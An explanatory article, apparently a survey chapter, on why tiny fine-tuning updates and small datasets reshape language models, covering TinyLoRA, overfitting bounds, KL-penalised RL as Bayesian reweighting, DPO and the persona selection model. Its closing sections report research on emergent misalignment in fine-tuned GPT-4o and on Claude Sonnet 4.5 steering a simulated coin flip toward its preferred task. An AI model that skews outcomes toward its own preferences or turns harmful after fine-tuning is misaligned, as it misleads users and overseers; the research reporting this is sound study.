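Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that the 13 numbers only change its style, for example by making its answers longer. The size of the update supports the claim about knowledge, because 26 bytes can hold only about 26 letters of text, too little for much mathematics. The model must therefore already have contained the methods it used. But a small update can activate existing abilities, however complex, so its size does not show whether it changes a format, a habit or a way of reasoning.

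### Why demonstrations need larger updates

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning with so few parameters. It raised the score from the 76% baseline to 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters.

Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to what each method requires the model to store. A demonstration contains the reasoning that solves the problem, along with details such as wording and layout, and the training loss covers all of it equally. A small update cannot store everything. In reinforcement learning, the only useful information is the reward, which is at most one bit per attempt. The attempts also differ in irrelevant ways, but these differences have no consistent relation to the reward, so their effects tend to cancel out over repeated sampling.

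This is plausible, but the comparison changes two things at once. The demonstrations came from a dataset, while the reinforcement learning used the model's own responses. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained TinyLoRA updates by having the model being trained write its own responses and using a stronger model's probabilities to correct every token. This signal is far denser than a reward, yet in mathematics it led to about 10% higher rewards than direct reinforcement learning after the same number of training steps. They trained 3,984 parameters, so the result may not hold for 13. Still, it suggests that the difficulty with demonstrations comes more from imitating somebody else's text than from the amount of information in each example.

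### Searching without gradients

With so few parameters, training does not need gradients. Kulkarni and colleagues tuned between one and eight TinyLoRA parameters with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of computation. Their program picks values for the parameters, has the language model attempt 256 problems, and records how many it gets right. The program then fits a statistical model to all the results so far and uses that model to choose the next values.

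The search exceeded the final accuracy of reinforcement learning after about 2,000 responses, whereas a typical reinforcement learning run generated 101,000. These figures are averages over four families of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, with up to four trainable parameters, and are for models that always choose the most probable token. When the Qwen2.5-7B base model sampled its answers instead, training four parameters raised its MATH-500 score by 10.3 points with the search and by 6.9 with reinforcement learning.

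Most other models gained little. With up to four parameters, reinforcement learning changed the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B by at most 1.9 points, and the search did about as well. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct barely improved under either method. The search even made this model slightly worse, because each score had a standard error of about three points and the search picked settings that had scored well by chance. With four parameters, it estimated a gain of 2.3 points on the training distribution, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell by one point. Tuning only four parameters can therefore still fit noise when the real effect is close to zero.

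With two parameters, the search raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27.3 points when the model always chose the most probable token. Part of the gain came from stopping this base model from repeating itself, which often kept it from finishing an answer. Kulkarni and colleagues found that a single TinyLoRA direction can switch the repetition off. Curbing repetition also produced gains in the single-problem experiments, and it is closer to removing an obstacle than to teaching the model mathematics.

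### A limit on overfitting

A model with billions of adjustable weights could memorise a few thousand training examples and fail on everything else. If the fine-tuning update has a short description, we can use simple mathematics to limit how much worse the model does on new examples than on the training examples.

Take the 208-bit update. There are 2²⁰⁸ possible updates of this length, and training picks one of them. Suppose that the training set has m problems, drawn at random from all problems of the same kind. For any single update chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, puts the chance that its accuracy on the training problems exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε at no more than e^(−2mε²). Training may pick any of the updates, so the chances have to be added up, which gives at most 2²⁰⁸ · e^(−2mε²). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

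ε = √( (208 ln 2 + ln 20) / 2m ).

For 7,500 problems, the top of the fraction is about 147 and the bottom is 15,000, so ε is about 0.10. With 95% confidence, the model's accuracy on its training problems is at most ten points higher than its accuracy on new ones. If it solves 91% of the training problems, it should solve at least 81% of new ones. That would confirm an improvement over the 76% baseline but not over the 88.2% baseline.

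The same formula gives an ε of about 2,400 for all 7.6 billion weights at 16 bits each. Two accuracies cannot differ by more than 1, so an ε this large does not limit the difference between them.

Aghajanyan and colleagues had already derived a bound of this type, in which the true error is at most the training error plus a term proportional to √(d/m), however many weights the model has. The bound applies only to models trained within the d chosen directions, not to ordinary fine-tuning. It also leaves out a constant that makes a large difference in practice. If each of the 207 numbers for MRPC takes 32 bits, the formula above gives an ε of 0.79, which is useless for a yes-or-no question. For QQP it gives 0.15, even though the update is almost four times as long, because QQP has about 100 times as many examples.

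The argument works only if researchers fix the code, meaning the rule that turns bits into a finished model, before they look at the training problems. Otherwise they could train any model and then define a code in which a single bit stands for it. For TinyLoRA, the code includes the random matrices, the number of parameters, how the layers share them and the precision of each number. Any choice made after seeing the problems adds bits to the description. Picking the best of 1,024 random seeds, for example, would add 10 bits.

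The pretrained weights are also part of the code, and this condition is harder to meet for them. If a model saw the training problems during pretraining, its weights depend on them and the calculation no longer holds. GSM8K has been public since 2021 and may have been in Qwen's training data, so the ten-point limit is more an illustration than a guarantee.

In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues published the first bounds of this kind that are tight enough to be useful for billion-parameter models trained with RLVR. They trained a large LoRA update on Qwen3.5-4B, then trained a TinyLoRA update of 3,984 numbers to reproduce its behaviour, and rounded each number to one of five values. The compressed updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The bound does not depend on how training finds an update, so they could use a large update for the search and count only the bits of the small one. To account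 for the randomness of sampling, they treated it as noise drawn separately from the model, so that the problem, the noise and the update together determine each response.

Zhu and colleagues calculated bounds for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. With 95% confidence, the trained models' accuracy on new problems is at least 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy. These lower bounds are only 6 to 11 points below the accuracy the small-update models achieved. They constructed the code carefully, fixing the random seed and the positions of the updates in advance and adding four bits for choosing among ten rounding schemes. The problems they used came largely from existing datasets, however, so the doubt about pretraining applies here too.

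These guarantees cover new problems from the same source as the training set. Accuracy on such problems also rises when a model merely learns to use the required answer tags, so the guarantees don't show that training gave the base model new capabilities, although Zhu and colleagues take them as a sign that it did.

### How one example affects other prompts

The bound limits overfitting but does not explain how training on one example changes the model's answer to another. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) offers a mechanism. It examines why a model with 100 million weights can learn a task from a couple of dozen examples without overfitting.

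Let f(x) be a score that the model gives for an input x, such as the score for the word "great" after a film review. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much f(x) would change if each weight increased slightly. A training step on an example x′ moves the weights along the gradient for x′. If the step is small, the score for any other input x changes by approximately

−η · χ · K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

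Here η is the learning rate and χ measures how strongly the loss changes with the score on the training example. The kernel K multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results, so it is large when the scores on the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way.

Training on one example changes the model's score on another input in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. In a model with two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and a χ of −1, a step on an example with the gradient (3, 1) raises that example's own score by 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.10. The same step raises the score of a second input, with the gradient (2, 1), by 0.01 × (6 + 1) = 0.07, although the model never trained on it. The score of a third input, with the gradient (1, −3), does not change because the dot product is zero.

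The formula describes a whole training run only if the gradients stay roughly the same throughout, which requires the weights to stay close to their starting values. Malladi and colleagues argue that a good prompt makes this possible. If the input ends with "It was" and a blank, the model can classify a review by choosing between "great" and "terrible", a task very similar to pretraining. Its predictions are then nearly right before fine-tuning begins, so χ is small and the weights change little. A model with a new, randomly initialised output layer does not start out nearly right. In experiments on 14 language tasks, the kernel approximation performed well only with a meaningful prompt.

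This view also helps explain why so few directions can be enough. When the gradients stay fixed, every training step moves the weights along the examples' gradients, so n examples with one score each can move them in at most n directions. Projecting the gradients onto random directions also roughly preserves their dot products. With 200 directions, the typical error is about 7% of the product of the two gradients' lengths, so training along those directions affects other inputs almost as full fine-tuning does. With 13 directions, the error would be about 28%, so the explanation fits Aghajanyan and colleagues' results better than TinyLoRA's, which may depend more on using directions from the model's own weights.

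Malladi and colleagues used small classification datasets to study models that fill in blanks. Their kernel for Adam, the usual training algorithm, covers only the early stages of training, and a long reinforcement learning run may change the gradients too much for any fixed kernel to apply. Shared gradients could explain why models that Hewitt and colleagues trained only on poems also began to follow other instructions, but confirming this would require measuring the gradients on both kinds of prompt.

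### Few parameters are not few examples

The main objection to using intrinsic dimension to explain why small datasets work is that most of these studies did not use small datasets. RoBERTa-Large needed only 207 parameters for MRPC but learned them from about 3,700 examples, and it learned its 774 parameters for QQP from about 363,000. The 13-parameter run used 90,000 scored attempts to set 208 bits, making three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each. Zhu and colleagues used between 440,000 and 2.5 million problems for each of their updates. Conversely, a single mathematics problem can improve a model when training can change all its weights. A small number of parameters therefore does not guarantee that few examples are needed, or the reverse.

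The bound connects them, but it is of little use for very small datasets. With 1,000 examples, about as many as LIMA used, it guarantees a gap of at most ten points only if the update fits into 24 bits, or three bytes. Even TinyLoRA's 26 bytes are too many. For a single example, the formula gives no useful limit for any update. Real models can generalise much better than the bound's worst case, so training on small datasets can still succeed, but the bound does not explain why it does. The kernel view is more promising because it starts from a few dozen examples, but it depends on the pretrained model already being nearly right.

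The low intrinsic dimension also needs explaining. Aghajanyan and colleagues describe pretraining as learning to compress language tasks, so that a better model needs a shorter description of each new task. They leave open why learning to predict hidden words should shorten the description of tasks the model has never seen. Without that explanation, saying that fine-tuning works because its intrinsic dimension is low mostly restates the observation that pretraining makes new tasks easy to learn. The length of an update also depends on the method used to encode it, which is one reason to look for a common measure such as program length.

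Prasad and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension they measured on training problems predicted accuracy on new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A simpler measure did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.82: how predictable each style of solution was to the base model, token by token, before any fine-tuning. A low dimension may therefore largely be a sign that the base model already gives a reasonable probability to the responses it is trained to produce.

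## Reweighting the answers of the base model

Post-training seems to need to change less when the base model already gives the desired responses a reasonable probability. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best possible trained model multiplies the base model's probability of each response by a factor that depends only on the response's reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This relationship is exact. On the reweighting account, much of post-training does little more than this, and small datasets are enough because they only have to indicate which responses should get a larger factor.

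### The optimum of a penalised reward

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives to response y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. (In RLHF the starting point is usually the model after SFT, but the algebra is the same.) Training tries to maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

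Both sums run over all possible responses. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The terms in square brackets do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Replacing the square brackets with Z π*(y) then gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*),

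where KL(π ‖ π*) is the KL divergence of π from π*. Training cannot change the first term. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the optimum. Any other model falls short of it by exactly β times its divergence from π*.

Two responses with the same reward keep their relative odds, so properties that don't affect the reward stay much as pretraining left them. If raters judge answers only on tone, for example, the optimal policy leaves the relative odds of equally polite answers unchanged, whatever facts they state.

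### Common and rare responses

If β is 0.2 and one response earns one unit more reward than all the others, its factor is exp(1/0.2), or about 148, times theirs. If the base model gave this response a probability of 2%, its odds rise from 2:98 to about 297:98, a probability of 75%. If the base model gave it a probability of one in a million, the same reward raises that only to about 0.015%. In 1,000 attempts, the model would have only a 14% chance of producing it at least once.

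The table shows how the result depends on β.

| β | Factor | Starting from 2% | Starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 13% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 75% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | almost 100% | 99.8% |

A rare response becomes more likely than a common one when its reward advantage exceeds β times the logarithm of the ratio between their base probabilities. Li and Liu point out that this threshold can make behaviour change suddenly. In the last column, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the model from almost never giving a response to almost always giving it.

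An increase in a response's probability from 2% to 75% can look like a new skill on a benchmark, but the same training signal would leave a one-in-a-million response too rare to notice. This is a good reason to start with demonstrations. If a little supervised fine-tuning raises a response from one in a million to 2%, a modest reward can then make it common. Otherwise, a developer has to weaken the penalty, offer a larger reward or search for the response by other means.

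### The base model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the probability of each response before any evidence about what people want. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. A medical test works in the same way. If sick people are 148 times as likely as healthy people to test positive, a positive result raises a 2% chance of disease to 75%, but raises a one-in-a-million chance only to 0.015%.

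In one of their examples, r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. When β is 1, the optimum is the base model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. Suppose the base model is equally likely to give either of two replies, one with a 90% chance of being inoffensive and the other with a 30% chance. The optimum favours the first reply by 3 to 1. Lowering β to 0.5 squares the likelihood ratio, as if two independent judges had approved the reply, so the odds become 9 to 1.

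The posterior does not depend on the method a developer uses to reach it. Korbak and colleagues therefore compare training with filtering, in which a program discards unacceptable responses and draws new ones. A filter can reproduce the 2% example without any training if it keeps every high-reward response and each of the others with a probability of 1 in 148. It then keeps about one draw in 38, and 75% of the responses it keeps are high-reward. In principle, then, a user with the base model and the reward could get the same answers as from the trained model by drawing enough responses.

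Without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-reward response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would be optimal even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. In their view, the penalty therefore does more than protect against a faulty reward model, because it makes the goal of training a varied distribution instead of a single best response.

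In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) extends the idea to pretraining. He found that using human feedback from the start of pretraining tends to work better than using it only in fine-tuning. This does not follow from Bayes' rule alone, since a posterior does not depend on when the evidence arrives. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning does not fully reach the posterior.

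### Preference pairs and demonstrations

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x),

where x is the prompt and π_ref is the reference model. The difficult part is Z(x), a sum over every possible response. But Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the usual model of human preferences depends only on the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the loss for training a reward model gives the DPO loss:

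−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

DPO's objective therefore has the same optimum as RLHF's. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO worked at least as well as RLHF in tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Even a mild preference can lead to a large change in the model's odds. If people choose one response over another three times out of four, the gap between the rewards is log 3, or about 1.1. With β at 0.2, the optimum multiplies the odds between the two responses by 3⁵, or 243. But many datasets have only one label per pair, and the DPO loss on a single pair keeps falling as the two probabilities move further apart, so the penalty doesn't limit how far they move.

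The derivation also fits best when the reference model wrote both responses. When another model wrote them, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data. For many of Olmo 3's pairs, other models wrote both responses, so the reference model may give both a tiny probability. Raising the probability of one relative to the other does not guarantee that either becomes likely.

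Li and Liu extend the formula to supervised fine-tuning. They write it in terms of energy, which here is just a negative reward, so training favours low-energy responses. They then ask which energy would make the optimum equal to p_demo, the distribution of the demonstrations. The answer is

E(x, y) = −β log( p_demo(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ exp(−E/β), where π₀ is the answer's probability under the base model and E is its energy. Setting E = −β ln(p_demo/π₀) cancels π₀ and leaves p_demo, the answer's frequency in the demonstrations. Suppose that 40% of the demonstrations for a prompt give a certain answer, which the base model gives 0.5% of the time. The ratio p_demo/π₀ is 80, so with β = 0.2 the energy is about −0.88, and the demonstrations act like a reward of 0.88 for that answer.

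The same algebra works for any demonstrations to which the base model gives some probability, so this is not evidence that supervised fine-tuning only reweights. As Li and Liu acknowledge, fine-tuning never computes the energy. The size of the energy is more informative. With β at 0.2, each tenfold fall in the base probability adds 0.46 to the equivalent reward, which grows without limit as the base probability approaches zero, and at that extreme "reweighting" is no longer a useful description.

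Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also treat rare responses differently. The supervised loss is largest for the demonstrations to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so a one-in-a-million response produces a strong training signal once someone writes it as a demonstration. In reinforcement learning, the response produces a signal only after the model generates it.

### Does the penalty reduce the data needed?

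*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proved that the penalty can make learning from preferences more data-efficient. Let ε be the amount by which the trained model falls short of the optimum, counting both reward and penalty. The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε² without a penalty, but as 1/ε for small ε with a penalty and adequate coverage. Reducing ε tenfold then takes ten times as much data instead of 100 times.

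The derivation of the optimum shows that a model trained on a slightly wrong reward falls short by β times its divergence from π*. For small errors in the reward, this divergence grows with the square of the error. Estimation errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n for n samples, so the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Without a penalty, the model always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. If that response is the wrong one, the loss can be as large as the error in the reward.

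The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The true reward function is among those the learner considers, and rewards have a fixed upper bound, B.
- People choose between two responses with a probability that depends only on the gap in reward.
- The learner can find the best-fitting reward function and the exact optimum for it.
- The reference model has good coverage, so a reward function that is accurate on its responses cannot be badly wrong elsewhere.

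The advantage also appears only when the error ε is smaller than β. If β is 0.2 and constants are left out, the two rates give 50 and 100 samples for an error of 0.1, but 500 and 10,000 for an error of 0.01. The constants can be large. For preference data, they include e^B, which is about 148 if the reward bound B is 5. DPO doesn't bound its implied reward, and Zhao, Ye and colleagues note that this makes overfitting more likely.

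Coverage is the most demanding assumption. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) explains that its strictest form requires the reference model to give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C for some constant C. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so C would have to be at least 10⁵⁰⁰. However, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that covering the optimum is both necessary and sufficient. C is then the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimum and its probability under the reference model, which is about 38 in the 2% example.

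Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, this ratio cannot exceed exp(1/β). A learner can therefore use its estimates as they are, without penalising uncertain responses, and still achieve the 1/ε rate. But their guarantee includes the factor exp(1/β), which is about 148 when β is 0.2 and about 485 million when β is 0.05.

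These results have little direct bearing on real preference datasets. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates for a learner that treats every prompt and response separately. The faster rate begins only when the number of samples exceeds roughly S·A·C/β², where S is the number of prompts and A is the number of possible responses to each. For 1,000 prompts with 100 possible responses each, a β of 0.2 and a C of 38, that is about 95 million ratings, whereas UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs.

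Real models need far less data because they generalise between prompts. In the theorems, this corresponds to a small set of candidate reward functions, which the proofs assume. Human labels also do not all follow one reward function. Deng and colleagues found that training on 10% of UltraFeedback worked better than training on all of it, which should not happen if they did. The theory is most useful for showing that small datasets depend on a simple reward and a reference model that already gives good responses a reasonable probability.

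*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves an even faster rate for an easier goal. If the learner only has to identify the best response to each prompt, a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε) is enough. Once the estimates are good enough to rank the best response first, improving them further makes no difference. The proof requires the best response to beat every alternative by a fixed margin. Kang's simulation had only six possible responses and a true margin of at least 0.27. Such a margin is unlikely in real text, where a response has many near-identical versions. The theorem does not cover differences too small for users to notice, though these may not matter in practice.

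### Which pretrained format wins

Reweighting should bring out responses that pretraining made available. This is difficult to test on published base models because their developers seldom disclose all the training data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mathematical text and worked solutions in recognisable formats. The solutions from TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 were in two different styles of code, and those from OpenMathInstruct2 were in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, rewarding only correct answers.

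| Model size | Solutions in pretraining | Format before reinforcement learning | Format after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three datasets | Mixed | TinyGSM code |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and 4 passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM code |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and 8 passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar to the row above | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
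| 1 billion | All three datasets | Mixed, with ordinary language least common | Ordinary language |

In each case, the model came to write almost all its answers in one format from pretraining. The first model made this shift during its first pass over the problems, when its accuracy also rose most. The models usually shifted to the format in which they were most accurate, but not always. In the third row, TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start, but the model shifted to the other format and its overall accuracy fell. The larger model shifted to ordinary language, although that was its rarest format and TinyGSM was initially more accurate.

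These results support the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies what pretraining supplied, but they could hardly have shown the opposite. All three datasets contain generated solutions to problems based on GSM8K's training set. The models had therefore already been trained on suitable formats for this kind of problem, and reinforcement learning put little pressure on them to develop a new one.

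The results also fit the formula less well than they seem to. The main experiments used a tiny penalty (β = 0.001). At that value the optimum is essentially the base model's distribution conditional on a correct answer, so if two formats both produce correct answers to a problem, both should survive. When the researchers raised β to 0.01, the model did keep some solutions in ordinary language, with similar accuracy on a single attempt, even though the optimum is practically the same for both values.

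The difference must therefore come from how training proceeds. If one format accounts for 28% of the correct answers, abandoning all the others incurs a penalty of only 0.0013 units of reward when β is 0.001. A penalty that small does little to prevent a drift towards one format. The loss of variety was measurable in pass@64, which fell slightly by the end of training with the smaller penalty but held steady with the larger one.

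### The optimum and the path to it

The formula describes the best possible model, but real training may stop far from it. With β at 0.02 and a reward of 1 for success, for example, that model would almost always fix the ten-step bug that a model fixes once in 10 billion attempts, but in practice the model would never earn the reward during training.

Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their Bayesian reading does not explain why, during RLHF, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The pattern would follow if training passed through the optimum for successive values of β, from large to small, and the base model's rewards were normally distributed with standard deviation s. The average reward would then rise by s√(2·KL), so a divergence of 8 would raise the average by four standard deviations. However, nothing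 in the derivation requires training to take this route.

Many current runs, including Olmo 3's, also leave out the penalty. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps a model close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model is reliable, which is unnecessary when a program can check the answers. Removing it also saves memory. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that training without the penalty improved mathematical performance more, because the penalty grows without limit on tokens to which the reference model assigns very low probability. But the penalty helped preserve factual accuracy and the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy. *Ring-Zero* (2026) still uses the penalty for stability in the first stage of reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter base model.

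Training without a penalty can still depend heavily on the base model's probabilities. According to the mathematical analysis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model trained this way collapses to the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. Suppose three valid strategies have base probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%. With a vanishingly small penalty, the optimal model uses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas a model trained without a penalty ends up using only the first.

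Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, likewise found that reinforcement learning on a model's own responses tends towards solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from it. The two findings are compatible because collapse onto the most common strategy loses variety but keeps the model fairly close to where it started. In the example, keeping all three strategies gives a divergence of 2.3, settling on the most common gives 2.8 and settling on the rarest gives 4.6. Reweighting therefore remains a reasonable description of many runs without a penalty, even though the exact formula no longer applies.

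### One prompt at a time

The formula also treats each prompt separately, which is a more serious problem for explaining small datasets. If training rewards answers to 1,000 prompts, the formula doesn't explain why answers to any other prompt would change. Applied literally to LIMA, it predicts a model that answers its 1,000 training questions well but continues every other question as if it were text on a web page.

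Training a real model on some prompts does change its answers to others. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on all three datasets. After reinforcement learning on grade-school problems alone, its score on the harder competition problems of MATH-500 rose from 33.4% to 43.8%. In RLHF, the reward model provides part of the explanation, since it can score responses to new prompts. But a theory must still explain why the reward model generalises and how the language model behaves on prompts that never appeared in training.

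Shared gradients are one possible explanation for why training on a few prompts changes a model's answers to many others. The Bayesian reading suggests another. If the base model's answers to many prompts depend on a common hidden variable, such as the character who is supposed to be writing, then evidence from a few prompts could change the answers to all of them.

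## Selecting a persona: why a few examples change behaviour on unrelated prompts

An author's knowledge, temperament and purpose affect every sentence they write, so the opening lines of a web page are evidence about the rest. A base model that predicts text well has learned to use that evidence. According to the persona account, post-training relies on the same ability. A few examples change which author or character the model simulates, and this changes its responses even to prompts quite unlike those in the examples.

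### Reweighting hidden causes

Let z stand for the hidden cause of a piece of text, such as its author, the character who is speaking or the task at hand. The probability that a base model gives to response y after prompt x is then a weighted average over these causes:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z) p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every z. Here p(z) is the weight of a cause, and p(y | x, z) is how likely that cause is to produce the response. (In a real model, the weights also depend on the prompt.) If training on a prompt x₁ and a response y₁ works like evidence, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

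p(z | x₁, y₁) = p(z) p(y₁ | x₁, z) / p(y₁ | x₁).

Reweighting the responses to one prompt leaves other prompts alone, but new weights on z affect every response that depends on z.

Suppose a base model gives 98% weight to the possibility that a question belongs to a list of exercises, and 2% to the possibility that it is addressed to a patient expert. The expert answers half of all questions, while questions in a list of exercises are followed by an answer 0.5% of the time, so the model answers about 1.5% of questions. A demonstration of a question with its answer is 100 times as likely to come from the expert as from a list of exercises, so one demonstration raises the expert's weight to 67%. The model then answers 34% of questions, whatever their subject. A second demonstration raises the weight to 99.5% and the share of questions answered to just under 50%.

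More demonstrations of this kind can't raise the share above 50%, because the expert answers only half the time. To raise it further, training has to change the expert as well as select it. *R²A* (2026) calls these two parts of a model's behaviour persona selection and persona realization.

The idea comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) with the first Bayesian explanation. If a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". Xie and colleagues treat each pretraining document as the product of a hidden concept, such as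 the conventions of a short biography, and the examples in the prompt as evidence about which concept applies.

After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is proportional to exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r is −1, ten examples shrink the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of about 22,000. The proof requires that the model has learned the right concept and that each example provides more information about it than the prompt's odd format obscures. The format is odd because few real documents jump from one person's nationality to another's.

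*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this approach to steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activations directly. Applying the approach to fine-tuning is a bigger step, because fine-tuning changes the weights, which Xie and colleagues' proof does not cover.

### How many comparisons it takes to pick a persona

Suppose a base model can simulate 1,000 equally likely personas, and a developer wants one of them. Singling it out takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the developer needs at least 10 comparisons even if every label is right. If each label is right 90% of the time, a comparison supplies at most

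1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits,

and the minimum rises to 19. If labels are right 73% of the time, which is how often InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other, it is just over 60. The total grows slowly with the number of personas, since a million of them would require only 20 noiseless comparisons.

These figures are far below the size of any real preference dataset, partly because the toy example makes favourable assumptions. It assumes that every comparison splits the remaining personas in half, whereas real comparisons overlap. It also assumes that personas are separate and equally likely, and that the one the developer wants is among them. A persona with a starting weight of one in a million would take 20 bits to select, not 10. The example also ignores realization, so it can't be used to estimate how much data the model needs to play the chosen persona well.

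A dataset cannot distinguish between two personas that respond identically to all of its prompts, however many comparisons it contains. *MetaAI* raised this point against LIMA.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic named this view of AI assistants and stated it more fully in *The Persona Selection Model*, while noting that many others had discussed the idea before. Their two main claims are that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. Anthropic's shorter version, *The persona selection model*, adds that these refinements stay roughly within the space of existing personas.

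Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training should make the Assistant more like that character in general. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. A person who uses those names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model used German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its fine-tuning data contained no demonstrations of this.

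Studies of models' internal activations provide further evidence. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature in GPT-4o, meaning a recurring pattern in these activations, that controls how often fine-tuned versions behave harmfully. Marks and colleagues point out that the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in the activations that tracks how strongly a model acts as an assistant. This direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

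In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues studied when such directions form. At 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, they had the model continue stories about a character with a certain trait and about one with the opposite trait, then took the difference between the average activations. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the activations of the finished Instruct model made it express the traits more strongly. However, the directions kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The result shows that post-training inherits representations of character, which selection requires, but it doesn't prove that post-training works by selection.

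Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is. They judge a stricter view, that fine-tuning is simply Bayesian conditioning, to be somewhat too strong for the evidence. In one of their tests, the user's side of a conversation announces a coin flip that will decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it dislikes, and the model has to continue the user's text. It made the coin land on the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other 1%. Over many variants, its base model gave each outcome about 50%, so post-training had changed text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

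They also cite findings that a small share of features, under 1% in one study, exist only after post-training. They warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for reuse look stronger than it is.

### Emergent misalignment

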